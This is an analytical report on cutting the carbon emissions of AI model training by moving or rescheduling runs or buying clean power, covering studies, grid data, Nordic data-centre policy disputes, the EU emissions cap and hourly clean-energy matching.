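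The conclusion is sound, but the example depends on which figure is used for Sweden's grid. Electricity Maps put it at 21 g/kWh in 2025, and at that value the job would emit 7.4 kg in Stockholm, slightly less than in Montréal. Even on Chen and colleagues' figures, choosing Stockholm over Montréal adds only 6 kg, while choosing either over Sydney avoids more than 250 kg. A better objection to renewable share is that it gives no credit for nuclear power, so even France's grid would get a worse combined score because it has so many reactors.

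### Changing the place or the time

Developers who can't move a job can run it when the grid is cleaner. Dodge and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with the same 11 jobs and 16 regions. "Flexible start" begins the job at whichever time in the next 24 hours gives the lowest emissions, then runs it without a break. "Pause and resume" runs the job only in the cleanest five-minute intervals. They tested this second method with a limit of 24 extra hours and with a limit of twice the job's normal duration. The table gives the average reduction in emissions across regions and seasons for five of the jobs.

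| Job | Normal length | Start up to 24 h later | Pause, up to 24 h longer | Pause, up to twice as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier (DenseNet-201) | under 30 min | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| Adapting BERT to a new task | 6 h | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Training BERT-small | 36 h | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Large image model (ViT-Huge) | 9 days | 0.5% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter language model | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

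Delaying a short job can cut its emissions a lot because the whole job fits inside the cleanest part of the day. In Azure's West US region, where carbon intensity varies widely, delaying the small image classifier cut its emissions by up to 80 percent. Delaying the eight-day run by up to a day cut emissions by less than 1.5 percent even in the best region, because a run that long averages out the daily swings.

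Pausing helps long runs more, but only if the developer can accept a much later finish. Pausing the eight-day run so that it took 16 days cut emissions by 11 percent on average and about 25 percent in the best region. These savings are upper limits because the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity and no time or energy lost in stopping and restarting. WattTime's forecasts reached only 24 hours ahead. The 256 chips would also be idle for half of the 16 days unless someone else could use them.

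Moving a training run from the dirtiest region to the cleanest cuts its emissions by 74 percent without delaying the result. This figure somewhat overstates the usual saving, because few developers start in the dirtiest region. A developer starting in a region at 400 g/kWh would halve emissions by moving to the cleanest one, which is still four times the average saving from pausing the run and twice the largest.

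### BLOOM and OPT

The usual real-world example is a pair of open language models from 2022, BLOOM and OPT, which are almost the same size (176 billion and 175 billion parameters). An international research project trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France, while Meta trained OPT on a grid with four times the carbon intensity. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the French-trained model, reports that BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT (433 MWh against 324 MWh) but emitted about two-thirds less CO2 equivalent (25 tonnes against 70 tonnes).

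The published figures understate the contrast between OPT and BLOOM. OPT's 324 MWh at 231 g/kWh comes to 75 tonnes, not the published 70. A review, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), lists OPT's emissions as 70 tonnes before PUE and 76 after it. OPT's electricity figure therefore seems to include cooling and other overheads, while BLOOM's leaves them out. Adding them at Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 brings BLOOM to about 520 MWh and 30 tonnes, so it used 60 percent more electricity than OPT and emitted 60 percent less.

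*LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's next family of language models, removes the effect of location to compare the models themselves. It estimates both models' electricity use with one formula and applies the US average of 385 g/kWh to each. The table shows its estimates for the models' own grids, and the emissions the same electricity use would produce at the US average.

| | BLOOM | OPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
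| Carbon intensity of own grid | 57 g/kWh | 231 g/kWh |
| Emissions on own grid | 27 t | 82 t |
| Emissions at 385 g/kWh | 182 t | 137 t |

Training BLOOM emitted a third as much carbon as training OPT, but it would have emitted a third more if both models had been trained on the same grid. BLOOM's lower emissions therefore came from its cleaner grid rather than from more efficient training.

### Surveys of many models

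In *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) tried to find out how often developers already use clean grids. They sampled 500 machine-learning papers published between 2012 and 2021 and emailed the first authors to ask where, on what hardware and for how long they had trained their models. Only 15 percent replied with enough detail, providing data on 95 models from 77 papers. The table sorts these models by the main energy source of the grid that powered them.

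| Main source | Models | Average carbon intensity (g/kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 38 | 512 |
| Gas | 23 | 351 |
| Hydropower | 19 | 101 |
| Oil | 12 | 454 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 147 |

In this table, 73 models ran mainly on fossil fuels and 22 on hydropower or nuclear energy. The paper's text gives 61 and 34 instead, apparently because it counts oil as low-carbon by mistake. The same sentence in the paper describes the low-carbon models as less than a quarter of the sample, which is true of 22 but not of 34.

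Half of the models in Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's sample came from the United States, and 18 came from China. The average carbon intensity of the electricity used was 372 g/kWh, against a world average of 475, so the models' developers used somewhat cleaner electricity than average but missed most of the possible reduction. The model with the longest training time took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia calculate that training it on the cleanest grid in the sample would have emitted about one-thirtieth as much, though still more than a tonne.

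They also write that models trained on hydropower emitted about a hundredth as much as models that used similar amounts of energy from coal or gas. That ratio holds only for the extremes. The carbon intensity of Canadian provinces in the sample went as low as 1.3 g/kWh, but the average for hydropower grids is a fifth of the average for coal grids.

Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted responded, and they may not be typical, since they may well have cared more about emissions than the rest. The models are also old and small. All 95 together emitted about 253 tonnes, less than half as much as GPT-3's training run.

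Wang and colleagues cover far more models, and more recent ones. They estimate that training the 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, including 23,000 tonnes in the United States and 20,000 in China. At recent average intensities for the two countries, those 43,000 tonnes correspond to roughly 100 GWh of electricity, which would have emitted about 2,000 tonnes at Sweden's 21 g/kWh. If the estimate is right and clean grids could have supplied the power, moving the American and Chinese training runs would have avoided about two-thirds of the emissions from training these models.

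They also ran a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with several others at once. Holding the amount of computation and the type of chip constant, they found a coefficient of 0.85 for carbon intensity, which means that a grid with twice the carbon intensity goes with about 80 percent higher emissions. This is close to the doubling that the basic formula predicts.

This is weaker support than it seems. The standard error is 0.36, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight effect to a more than proportional one. A second regression, which uses the number of parameters instead of the amount of computation, gives a coefficient of only 0.34, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues also calculated many of the emissions by multiplying electricity use by the grid's carbon intensity, often for a region they had only inferred. A regression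 on such data will find that emissions rise with carbon intensity because they built that relationship into the calculation.

The survey by Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia is circular in the same way, because they also calculated emissions from the reported location. The surveys do add information about where training takes place, and in each, most of it happens on grids that depend on fossil fuels.

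### What recent model reports add

A few developers have published enough about recent runs for readers to work out how a move would have changed their emissions. Morrison and colleagues give the most detailed account, for Olmo 3. The team trained the models on NVIDIA H100 chips in Texas and got the electricity's carbon intensity, 332 g/kWh, from the data-centre company and its supplier, Austin Energy. The final runs used an estimated 1,947 MWh and emitted 647 tonnes. Including experiments, failed runs and the generation of artificial training data, the whole project used about 12.3 GWh.

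The next table applies the 2025 averages for Sweden and France and the 2024 average for India to the same electricity. It leaves out the 172 tonnes of embodied emissions that Morrison and colleagues attribute to making the hardware, which moving the training run would not change.

| Grid | g/kWh | Final runs | Whole project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 21 | 41 t | 260 t |
| France | 32 | 62 t | 390 t |
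| Texas (actual) | 332 | 647 t | 4,080 t |
| India | 705 | 1,373 t | 8,670 t |

Moving only the final runs to Sweden would have saved about 600 tonnes, or 15 percent of the project's operational emissions, while moving everything would have saved 3,800 tonnes. Advice to move training usually refers to the final run, but for a project like this one, moving the experiments would save far more. The experiments should be nearly as easy to move, since they are also training jobs with no public users.

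About 675 tonnes of the reported emissions come from generating data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee. Morrison and colleagues applied the Texas carbon intensity there too, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The H100 section of the French supercomputer Jean Zay emits about 20 grams per chip-hour, compared with 435 grams for Olmo 3's final runs on the same type of chip. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the section uses 10,299 MWh a year for about 11.4 million chip-hours of work, which emits 223.5 tonnes at 21.7 g/kWh. Jean Zay also used less electricity per chip-hour, 0.9 kWh against 1.3, though the Olmo figure includes a rough allowance for other equipment while the French one comes from meters. Carbon intensity accounts for a factor of 15 in the 22-fold difference. However, the French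 carbon intensity counts only fuel burned at power plants, and a life-cycle value would reduce that factor to about 11.

Some reports of very low emissions use the carbon intensity of one type of power plant rather than that of the local grid. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) uses 4 g/kWh for training on the supercomputer LUMI, because LUMI runs entirely on hydropower from river plants without large reservoirs. That is lower than RTE's 6 g/kWh for hydropower in general and far below the 211 g/kWh that Lacoste and colleagues' old table gives for the Finnish grid. Finland's electricity is probably much cleaner now, but using 4 g/kWh for a job moved to Finland would assume that new jobs get river power as well.

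Researchers usually have to guess where the largest commercial models were trained. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimate that training GPT-4 used 32.8 GWh and caused about 12,200 tonnes of operational emissions. They applied the average US electricity mix because the developers are based in the United States. The ICT review cites a much lower estimate of 7.2 GWh and 3,088 tonnes, which works out at 429 g/kWh, the US average that Patterson and colleagues used for GPT-3. Because both estimates appear to use a US average, neither is evidence that location made a difference.

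Morand and colleagues also doubt that cleaner electricity can keep up with the growth of training. They simulated carbon intensity falling by up to 25 percent a year from 2019, which would leave it 82 percent lower by 2025, and concluded that even this would not stop emissions from rising. A particular run still emits less on a clean grid, but a developer can move from a dirty grid to a clean one only once. If the electricity used for training doubled every year, a 20-fold cut in carbon intensity would offset a little over four years of growth.

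## The objection that moving training only shifts emissions elsewhere

Most of the savings calculated so far come from multiplying a training run's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of a cleaner grid. Critics object that this measures the run's share of the grid's emissions, and that total emissions may not fall. A run that moves to Norway uses Norwegian hydropower, but the move doesn't give the dams more water. If their owners were already selling all the electricity they could produce, another buyer now gets its electricity from another power plant, which may burn gas or coal.

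The objection follows from how power systems meet demand. Dams, reactors, wind turbines and solar panels cost a lot to build and very little to run, so their owners sell almost everything they can produce, with or without a new customer. The plants with output to spare are mostly those that burn fuel, because their owners save money by running them less. When a developer moves a training run, fuel-burning plants near the old site produce less and those connected to the new site, perhaps in another country, produce more. Total emissions therefore change only by the difference between what the first group stops emitting and what the second group adds.

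Clean regions would also run short of servers if most developers moved their training there, as Lacoste and colleagues conceded. A company can install more servers at the clean site, but that increases the demand for clean power there.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer moves a 10 GWh training run, about five times the electricity of Olmo 3's final runs, from a gas-fired grid at 400 g/kWh to a hydropower grid that averages 20 g/kWh. Under location-based accounting, the run's emissions fall from 4,000 tonnes to 200. The real change depends on what would have happened to the 10 GWh of hydropower if the run had stayed. The table assumes that gas plants on the old grid cut their output by 10 GWh when the run leaves. It leaves out the hydropower's own emissions, which come mostly from building the dams and from their reservoirs and barely change with the run.

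| Without the run, the hydropower would have | Change at the old site | Change elsewhere | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gone to waste | −4,000 t | 0 | −4,000 t |
| replaced gas power abroad (400 g/kWh) | −4,000 t | +4,000 t | 0 |
| replaced coal power abroad (800 g/kWh) | −4,000 t | +8,000 t | +4,000 t |

The developer's accounts would record a cut of 3,800 tonnes in all three cases.

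If half the hydropower would otherwise have gone to waste and the other half would have replaced coal power, the move would not change total emissions. In general, a move cuts total emissions only if using one more kilowatt-hour causes fewer emissions at the new site than at the old one. These marginal intensities are harder to estimate than average intensities.

The old site matters as much as the new one. Moving a run off a coal-fired grid at 800 g/kWh would cut emissions there by 8,000 tonnes, so total emissions would stay the same in the worst case and fall by 8,000 tonnes in the best. Losses in power lines also slightly strengthen the case for moving. If 5 percent of the exported electricity were lost, the 10 GWh would have replaced only 9.5 GWh of coal power, and the increase in the bottom row would be 3,600 tonnes.

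A real hydropower grid moves between these cases during the year. A dam can usually save unused water for later, so water goes to waste only when the reservoir is full. In a wet spring, when reservoirs and export lines are full, a training run can use hydropower that would otherwise have gone unused. In a dry winter, the same run may cause the grid to import more electricity.

### The replies from 2021

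"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training", the 2021 Google-led paper that calculated GPT-3's emissions, addresses this objection because reviewers of early drafts had suggested that data-centre energy use was a zero-sum game, in which any job sent to a clean data centre pushes another into a dirtier one. The team disagreed and listed the assumptions behind this view that they considered false. Their replies were reasonable for Google in 2021, but the shortages of 2025 and 2026 have weakened most of them.

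The team argued that data centres have spare capacity, since companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle the rest of the time. They also argued that training doesn't compete with a data centre's other work, because Google trains large models on dedicated machines with their own network. The second argument weakens the first, because if training can't run on ordinary servers, it can't use the idle ones. The question is then whether the AI chips are idle.

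Few AI chips were idle in 2025 and 2026. The large cloud companies repeatedly told investors that customers wanted more AI computing than they could supply, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Developers also now use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer users' requests, so a company that gives its chips in a clean region to training may have to answer those requests from somewhere else. Even an idle chip uses more electricity once it has work to do, so using idle chips would avoid the shortage of servers but not the shortage of clean power.

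Another reply was that data centres can grow, because cloud companies buy much more land at a site than they need at first. But land is no longer the main obstacle. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), energy engineers in Hong Kong and Tianjin, estimate that a large data centre takes one to two years to commission, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. Long waits at crowded sites are a reason to move somewhere with a better grid, but several low-carbon regions now have queues too.

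Finally, the team argued that the supply of renewable energy isn't fixed. Grids often have more of it than they can use at some times of day, and the more customers buy, the more money investors have for new wind and solar plants. A long training run can use the surplus only part of the time, since it runs day and night. The claim about investment is harder to test, because testing it requires knowing what investors would have built without the extra customers. Ireland does show how fast supply and demand have grown.

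*Data Centers Want the Power Europe Needs to Cut Emissions* (Teige, 2026), an article in a newsletter on Nordic affairs, cites official figures on Irish electricity in 2025. Data centres used 23 percent of all metered electricity, 0.69 TWh more than the year before, while wind and solar generation rose by about 1 TWh. Emissions from Irish power plants still fell that year, but about seven-tenths of the new clean power only matched the growth in data centre demand. If that power had replaced gas power at 400 g/kWh instead, emissions would have fallen by about another 280,000 tonnes.

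Ireland's energy regulator has since stopped relying on investors to respond. Its connection policy requires new data centres to get at least 80 percent of their annual electricity from additional Irish renewable projects within six years of connecting. Rules like this make the team's reply more plausible, though a new data centre can run for years before those projects are built.

### How much spare power the cleanest grids have

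Advocates of moving training usually suggest Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland, Quebec and France. All six have very clean electricity, but none has a year-round surplus that would otherwise go to waste. Northern Norway and northern Sweden come closest to having one.

Norway exports more electricity than it imports in most years, and its net exports between 2021 and 2024 were about 12 to 19 TWh a year. It sends power to Sweden, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Some of those countries burn a lot of gas or coal, so a training run in southern Norway often uses hydropower that would have replaced fossil power abroad.

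Northern Norway has weak grid connections to the rest of the country and often produces more electricity than it can use or send elsewhere. Electricity there has been far cheaper than in the south in recent years, and a training run can use power that has few other buyers. Partly for this reason, the computing company Nscale is building an AI data centre near Narvik.

Demand is growing fast enough to use up the surplus. In November 2026 the grid operator Statnett reported that projects in central Norway were waiting for 2,792 megawatts of grid connections, including 1,646 megawatts for data centres. Running at full power all year, those data centres would use 14.4 TWh, about as much as Norway's net exports in a typical year. Statnett found that grid upgrades couldn't accommodate all the projects that were ready to go ahead. It also warned that higher demand without new local power plants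 would raise prices and could leave the region short of power in a dry year.

Statnett has paused new reservations of grid capacity until August 2027, although data centres that already have technical approval can still connect (Teige, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*, 2026). A developer who decides today to train in Norway therefore has to rent space in an existing or approved data centre, and may push out another customer.

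The effect on emissions depends on which customer is displaced. Four cryptocurrency miners used about 40 percent of the electricity of all Norwegian data centres in 2025, according to *Nkom-rapport* (Sævold, 2026), an article on a report by Norway's communications authority. If AI training outbid a miner and the miner shut down, the miner would not need replacement power. If the miner moved its machines to a coal-fired grid, the emissions would shift to that grid.

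In recent years, Sweden has exported roughly 30 TWh a year more electricity than it imported. Most of the surplus comes from hydropower and wind farms in the north, but most homes and factories are in the south, and the power lines between them can't always carry it all. When the lines are full, prices in the north can fall to nearly zero and some wind farms switch off. In those hours, a training run in the north takes almost no power from the rest of Europe, while a run in the south competes with exports to Germany, Poland and Denmark.

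Finland is closer to balance. A large reactor, Olkiluoto 3, began regular production in 2023, and wind power has grown quickly, but the country still needs imports in cold weeks with little wind.

France has by far the largest electricity surplus. Its net exports were about 90 TWh in each of 2024 and 2025, enough to run ten one-gigawatt data centres all year. Much of this electricity replaces power from gas plants in countries such as Italy, Belgium, Britain and Germany. When it does, moving a training run from a gas-fired grid to France would barely reduce total emissions, because the run would use electricity that would otherwise be exported. But French reactors sometimes run below full power when demand and prices are low, and a training run in those hours uses electricity that would not otherwise be generated.

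A data centre in Iceland competes for clean power with local industry rather than foreign buyers, because no power cable connects Iceland to another country. Aluminium smelters and other heavy industry use about four-fifths of the country's electricity. When reservoirs were low in the winter of 2021–22, the national power company Landsvirkjun cut deliveries to smelters, data centres and fishmeal factories, and some of the fishmeal factories burned oil instead.

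Quebec sells hydropower to New York and New England. If a training run in Quebec uses power that would otherwise be exported, US gas plants usually replace it, so moving the run from a gas-fired US grid to Quebec reduces emissions only slightly. Dry years since 2023 have cut Quebec's exports sharply. Under a 2023 law, new projects of five megawatts or more, including large data centres, need the provincial government's approval to get electricity.

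### The dispute over power for industry

The 10 GWh example assumes that the hydropower would otherwise be wasted or exported. But it might instead go to a factory that wants to stop burning fossil fuels, and that possibility became the main point of dispute over data centres in Norway in late 2026.

A developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre at Sarpsborg in south-eastern Norway. At full power, it would use 10 GWh every 33 hours. Teige reports that Fredrikstad, the neighbouring municipality, wanted to know how the project would affect local factories that are replacing fossil fuels with electric power. Borregaard, an industrial company in Sarpsborg, requested a fuller study of how much power would be left for established industry. In September, the municipal executive approved a planning programme for the site, but it does not include detailed studies of grid capacity, the regional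 power balance or electricity prices.

How much a factory could save with the same electricity depends on how it uses it. Natural gas emits about 200 g of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour of heat it contains, and a good boiler turns about 90 percent of that heat into something useful. An industrial heat pump can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Making steel with hydrogen from electricity takes around 3.5 MWh per tonne and avoids about 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with a coal-fuelled blast furnace. On these rough figures, 10 GWh of clean electricity avoids:

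| Use of the electricity | Emissions avoided |
| --- | --- |
| Heat pumps replacing gas boilers | 6,700 t |
| Hydrogen steelmaking replacing a blast furnace | 4,600 t |
| A training run leaving a gas-fired grid (400 g/kWh) | 4,000 t |
| Electric boilers replacing gas boilers | 2,200 t |

A training run that kept a heat pump off the grid would raise total emissions by about 2,700 tonnes, while one that delayed an electric boiler would cut them by about 1,800. So heat pumps should usually take priority over training, but not every factory should. The comparison assumes that the factory has no other way to get power, which is more likely on a grid with a connection queue than on one with a surplus.

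In August Norway's digitalisation minister opposed a licensing system for data centres because it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment (*Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026). In September the country's technology advisory board reported that data centres take up a lot of power capacity and create little local value, and Bredin and Løndal (*Ny rapport*, 2026) described demands from traditional industry for tighter rules. By 9 November the government had concluded that there was too little power for everyone in the queue (Tveitdal, *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, 2026).

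On 3 December, five parties with a majority in parliament agreed that data-centre companies should contribute to new power production, and that new rules for connecting data centres should be in place before Statnett lifts its pause (Tveitdal, 2026, *Flertall for strengere regulering av datasentre*). The parties also want a study of a licensing system. Three of them say such a system should stop data centres from crowding out existing industry. Parliament has provisionally scheduled the matter for 11 December. Denmark had already decided in November to put households, heat pumps and critical services ahead of most commercial data centres where its grid is full.

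On the day of the Norwegian agreement, the broadcaster NRK reported that Europe's planned data centres could use nearly all the renewable power the continent has added in recent years, even if companies build only half of them. Røise (2026), in *Datasentrene sluker mer strøm enn hele Norden produserer*, summarised the findings for the technology site Digi.no, under a subheading about electricity that should have gone to cutting emissions. He describes a nearly tenfold increase in Europe's annual electricity use, but that figure applies only to data centres.

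*Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) presents the results of a year-long project by the journalism organisation Investigate Europe with NRK and other media, the French group Data for Good and the consultancy Hubblo. The partners mapped about 2,900 data centres in 32 countries, about 800 of them still planned. They estimated the electricity use, water use and emissions of individual sites from commercial data, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images.

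| | Operating now | If companies build everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity per year | 77 TWh | 733 TWh |
| Emissions per year | 17 million t | about 130 million t |

The partners applied each country's mix of power plants, so these totals work out to about 220 g/kWh for today's data centres and about 180 for the planned ones. The project therefore estimates the data centres' share of emissions and doesn't test the zero-sum objection. Emissions would rise by about 260 million tonnes, more than double the study's estimate, if gas plants at 400 g/kWh supplied the extra 656 TWh, but only slightly if new wind and solar plants supplied all of it. Google objects that the estimate leaves out its clean-power contracts, and says it matched 82 percent of its Dutch electricity use with carbon-free power hour by hour in 2025.

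Companies won't build everything on the list, as Schmidt and Joyner acknowledge. Reynir Jóhannesson, who heads the Norwegian data-centre industry association, told NRK that the queue for power is long because it costs nothing to join, and compared it to handing out free lottery tickets. The European Commission projects only 114 TWh of data-centre demand in the EU in 2030. Euronews' *Could Europe’s AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026) gives a possible increase equal to Spain's electricity demand, roughly 250 TWh, which is well under half of the full build-out. Both figures are still more than twice the combined surplus of Norway and Sweden, which is about 50 TWh a year.

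### The effect of the EU's emissions cap

In Europe, the EU Emissions Trading System affects this argument because it caps the total emissions of power plants, large factories and some other sources. Each source must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. The rules adopted in 2023 cut the cap by 4.3 percent a year from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 percent a year from 2028. Norway and Iceland take part although they aren't EU members. Great Britain has a separate scheme.

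Suppose a training run in Sweden uses hydropower that would have replaced coal power in Germany. A German coal plant then burns more coal and needs 8,000 more allowances, leaving 8,000 fewer for everyone else. The price of allowances rises slightly until other companies emit 8,000 tonnes less, now or in a later year. Economists call this the waterbed effect because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another, and vice versa.

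The cap affects the case for moving differently depending on where the run comes from:

- **Into the cap.** If the run came from a gas-fired grid in the United States, American emissions fall by 4,000 tonnes and European emissions stay at the cap. The move saves 4,000 tonnes even if the hydropower would have replaced coal power.
- **Inside the cap.** If the run moved from Germany to Sweden, total emissions barely change in either direction. The German plants that now run less leave allowances for others to use, so the saving disappears along with the harm.
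- **Out of the cap.** If the run left Germany for a gas-fired grid in North Africa, emissions there rise, and the allowances it no longer needs let other Europeans emit more.

The cap is less rigid than this in practice. A reserve takes in some of the allowances that companies leave unused, and under the 2023 rules the EU cancels any it holds above 400 million. Extra demand for electricity leaves fewer unused allowances, so the reserve takes in fewer, the EU cancels fewer, and total emissions can rise somewhat. Governments can also loosen the cap if prices become too high, and many new data centres make that more likely. The cap also doesn't protect other electricity users, such as factories and households, from paying more for power and allowances when data centres take a larger share of both. Norwegian industry is complaining about this.

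Quebec also has a carbon market, shared with California, but it doesn't cover most of the American power plants that would make up for lost electricity exports from Quebec. The objection is therefore stronger for a run moved from the United States to Quebec than for one moved to Sweden.

### A model of moving data centres worldwide

In October 2026, Qu and colleagues published the most detailed study of where relocated computing could go. It covers new data centres in general, not only those used for training. For 2030, they compare two ways of dealing with data centres that are waiting for a grid connection. Companies can expand the local power supply with new transmission lines or their own generators, or they can build in places with spare power and send the computing there over fibre-optic cables.

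The model covers 149 countries and more than 240,000 high-voltage lines, and combines four scenarios for data-centre growth with nine for climate policy. It chooses sites to minimise the cost of building and running the data centres, plus a penalty for any capacity left without a connection. Emissions result from the choice of sites and are not part of the objective. About 5 percent of computing has to stay local, and most of the rest must be close enough to reply within 100 milliseconds, which is about 7,900 km with the delays that Qu and colleagues assume. They let a quarter of the work on AI chips, which would include most training, run anywhere in the world.

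Moving the computing lowers annual emissions from new data centres from 184.9 to 114.8 million tonnes, or 38 percent. The second figure includes 13.1 million tonnes from sending the data, which cancels about a sixth of the saving. The effect depends heavily on the route:

| Route | Change in emissions (million t of CO₂ a year) |
| --- | --- |
| United States to Canada | −54.4 |
| Central and Western Europe to the Nordic countries | −20.9 |
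| Europe to the Middle East | +1.4 |
| Europe to North Africa | +16.8 |

Emissions rise on the last two routes because the model places data centres where land, energy and fibre connections are cheap or plentiful, even if the grid there burns more gas or oil. In the model, a tenth of the relocated capacity leaves France, which has one of the cleanest grids in Europe.

The model's results also show the saturation that Lacoste and colleagues expected in 2019, with clean regions able to host much of the computing but not all of it. Canada takes 46.7 percent of the relocated capacity when data centres grow slowly, but 29.3 percent when they grow quickly, because suitable sites run short. Nordic countries take more than 60 percent of Europe's relocated capacity in the slow case, but in the fast case much of the remainder goes to the Middle East, where grids are dirtier.

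In the Nordic countries, more than 60 percent of the new capacity would run on its own generators, because renewable resources and land are cheap there. A data centre that builds its own wind farm takes less power from other users, so the objection applies less to this part of the Nordic saving. This part also depends on companies building those plants, rather than on the grid having spare power.

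The Canadian result is weaker. Qu and colleagues attribute the saving to the gap between the two grids' average emission factors, with Canada's more than 60 percent lower. They model transmission lines in detail for 24 countries but treat Canada as a single point, which leaves out the tenfold difference in carbon intensity between Alberta and Quebec and the limits on moving power between provinces. An average factor also leaves out how emissions change in New York and New England when Canadian hydropower stays at home. If much of that power would have replaced American gas power, the real saving could be far below 54.4 million tonnes.

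Central Europe and the Nordic countries share the EU's emissions cap, so other emitters could eventually use most of the allowances freed by the 20.9 million tonnes saved. For the route to North Africa, the 16.8 million tonnes is the increase in Africa minus a reduction in Europe. If other European emitters use the allowances that the data centres no longer need, the true increase is larger.

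## The case for changing the power supply instead of the location

Moving a training run lowers total emissions only if the new grid has clean power to spare, and most of the cleanest grids have little. Google and some other large companies put more effort into paying for new clean power plants to supply data centres where they already are.

Changing the power supply is appealing largely because it also works for computation that can't move. A wind farm on the data centre's grid supplies training and also inference, which has to stay fairly close to users. It keeps generating for 20 or 30 years, long after any one run has ended, whereas a developer who trains in Sweden needs spare Swedish power for every run.

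Google has the best figures for this view. In 2025 its electricity use rose by 37 percent, while emissions from its purchased energy and its own fuel fell by 2 percent, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions* (2026). It also signed agreements that year for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean capacity, as its chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. She compares the output to Greece's electricity use, about 50 TWh a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, used 44 TWh of energy in 2025, so one year's contracts would cover all of that once developers build the plants.

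The 2 percent fall is a market-based figure, so it already counts contracted power as clean. How much actual emissions fell depends on how the contracts affected electricity generation.

### From certificates to hourly matching

Electricity from every plant on a grid mixes together, so a company's claim to use clean power depends on certificates. A registry can issue an energy attribute certificate for each megawatt-hour that a wind farm or dam feeds into the grid, and whoever uses the certificate may claim that megawatt-hour as clean.

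The loosest arrangement is the unbundled certificate, which a power plant's owner sells separately from the electricity. The buyer keeps using ordinary grid power. Certificates from an old dam are often cheap, and the dam would generate the same amount of electricity without the sale.

Under annual matching, a company obtains clean power or certificates for as many megawatt-hours as it uses in a year. The clean power can be generated at different hours and far from where the company uses electricity. The law firm Linklaters gives the example of a German data centre that runs overnight on gas power and claims certificates for solar power generated during the day in Spain.

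In a power purchase agreement, a company agrees to buy the output of a particular plant at a set price, typically for 10 to 20 years and often before construction starts. In a "virtual" agreement, the plant sells its electricity on the local market. The company receives the certificates and pays or collects the difference between the market price and the agreed price. Most companies still count these purchases as annual totals.

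The strictest arrangement is hourly matching on the same grid. A company may then count only clean power generated in the same hour it used electricity, by plants on the grid that serves its data centre. This requires time-stamped certificates, known as granular certificates. The non-profit EnergyTag maintains a voluntary standard for them. Google began using granular certificates for its emissions claims in 2025, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's plans to use more.

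The difference between annual and hourly matching is large for training, because a run draws power day and night. Suppose a cluster uses 10 megawatts around the clock, or 240 MWh a day, on a grid at 478 g/kWh. Its owner contracts a solar farm that generates 30 megawatts for eight hours a day, which is also 240 MWh. Annual matching counts the cluster's emissions as zero. Hourly matching counts only the 80 MWh used during those eight hours as solar, so the other 160 MWh cause 76 tonnes of emissions a day.

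Annual matching can still be a fair measure here. The solar farm sends its surplus 160 MWh to other customers, and if coal and gas plants cut their output by that much at midday, the surplus makes up for the power the cluster uses at night. But if the region already has more solar power than it can use at midday, the surplus goes to waste and nothing offsets the 76 tonnes.

### A training run in Iowa

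Google's Iowa data centre is an example of hourly matching on the same grid. Patterson and colleagues put its emissions at 478 g/kWh before its wind contracts and 80 after them in December 2020. The drop means the contracts covered roughly five-sixths of the site's electricity. Iowa suits the method because it has strong winds at night.

Olmo 3's final runs, which used 1,947 MWh in Texas, would have had these emissions in Iowa and Sweden:

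| Where and how | g/kWh | Emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa, grid average | 478 | 931 t |
| Iowa, after hourly matching with local wind | 80 | 156 t |
| Iowa, after annual matching of all electricity | 0 | 0 t |
| Sweden, grid average | 21 | 41 t |

Hourly matching cuts the run's total emissions by 775 tonnes, compared with 890 for a move to Sweden. Wind contracts in the right place can therefore deliver most of the savings from moving, at least on paper. The 80 g/kWh figure counts wind power as emission-free, and using RTE's life-cycle factor of 16 g/kWh would add about 26 tonnes. Annual matching gives the lowest total in the table, although it requires the least from the buyer.

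### Whether a contract adds clean power

In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge and colleagues object to using figures like 80 g/kWh to decide where a job should run, writing that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy". They want developers to choose a region by its grid's emissions and ignore certificates and power contracts. That would rule out Iowa, which is the cleanest of Google's three listed US sites when contracts are counted but the dirtiest when they are not.

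Dodge and colleagues are right about a researcher choosing a region for one job. The wind farms already under contract will generate the same amount wherever the job runs, so the job adds its full electricity use to whichever grid it joins. Their objection is weaker against a company that plans a data centre and signs contracts in proportion to its expected use, because the company decides on the demand and the new supply together. Also, no one on a shared grid, including a developer who trains in Sweden, can choose which megawatt-hours they use.

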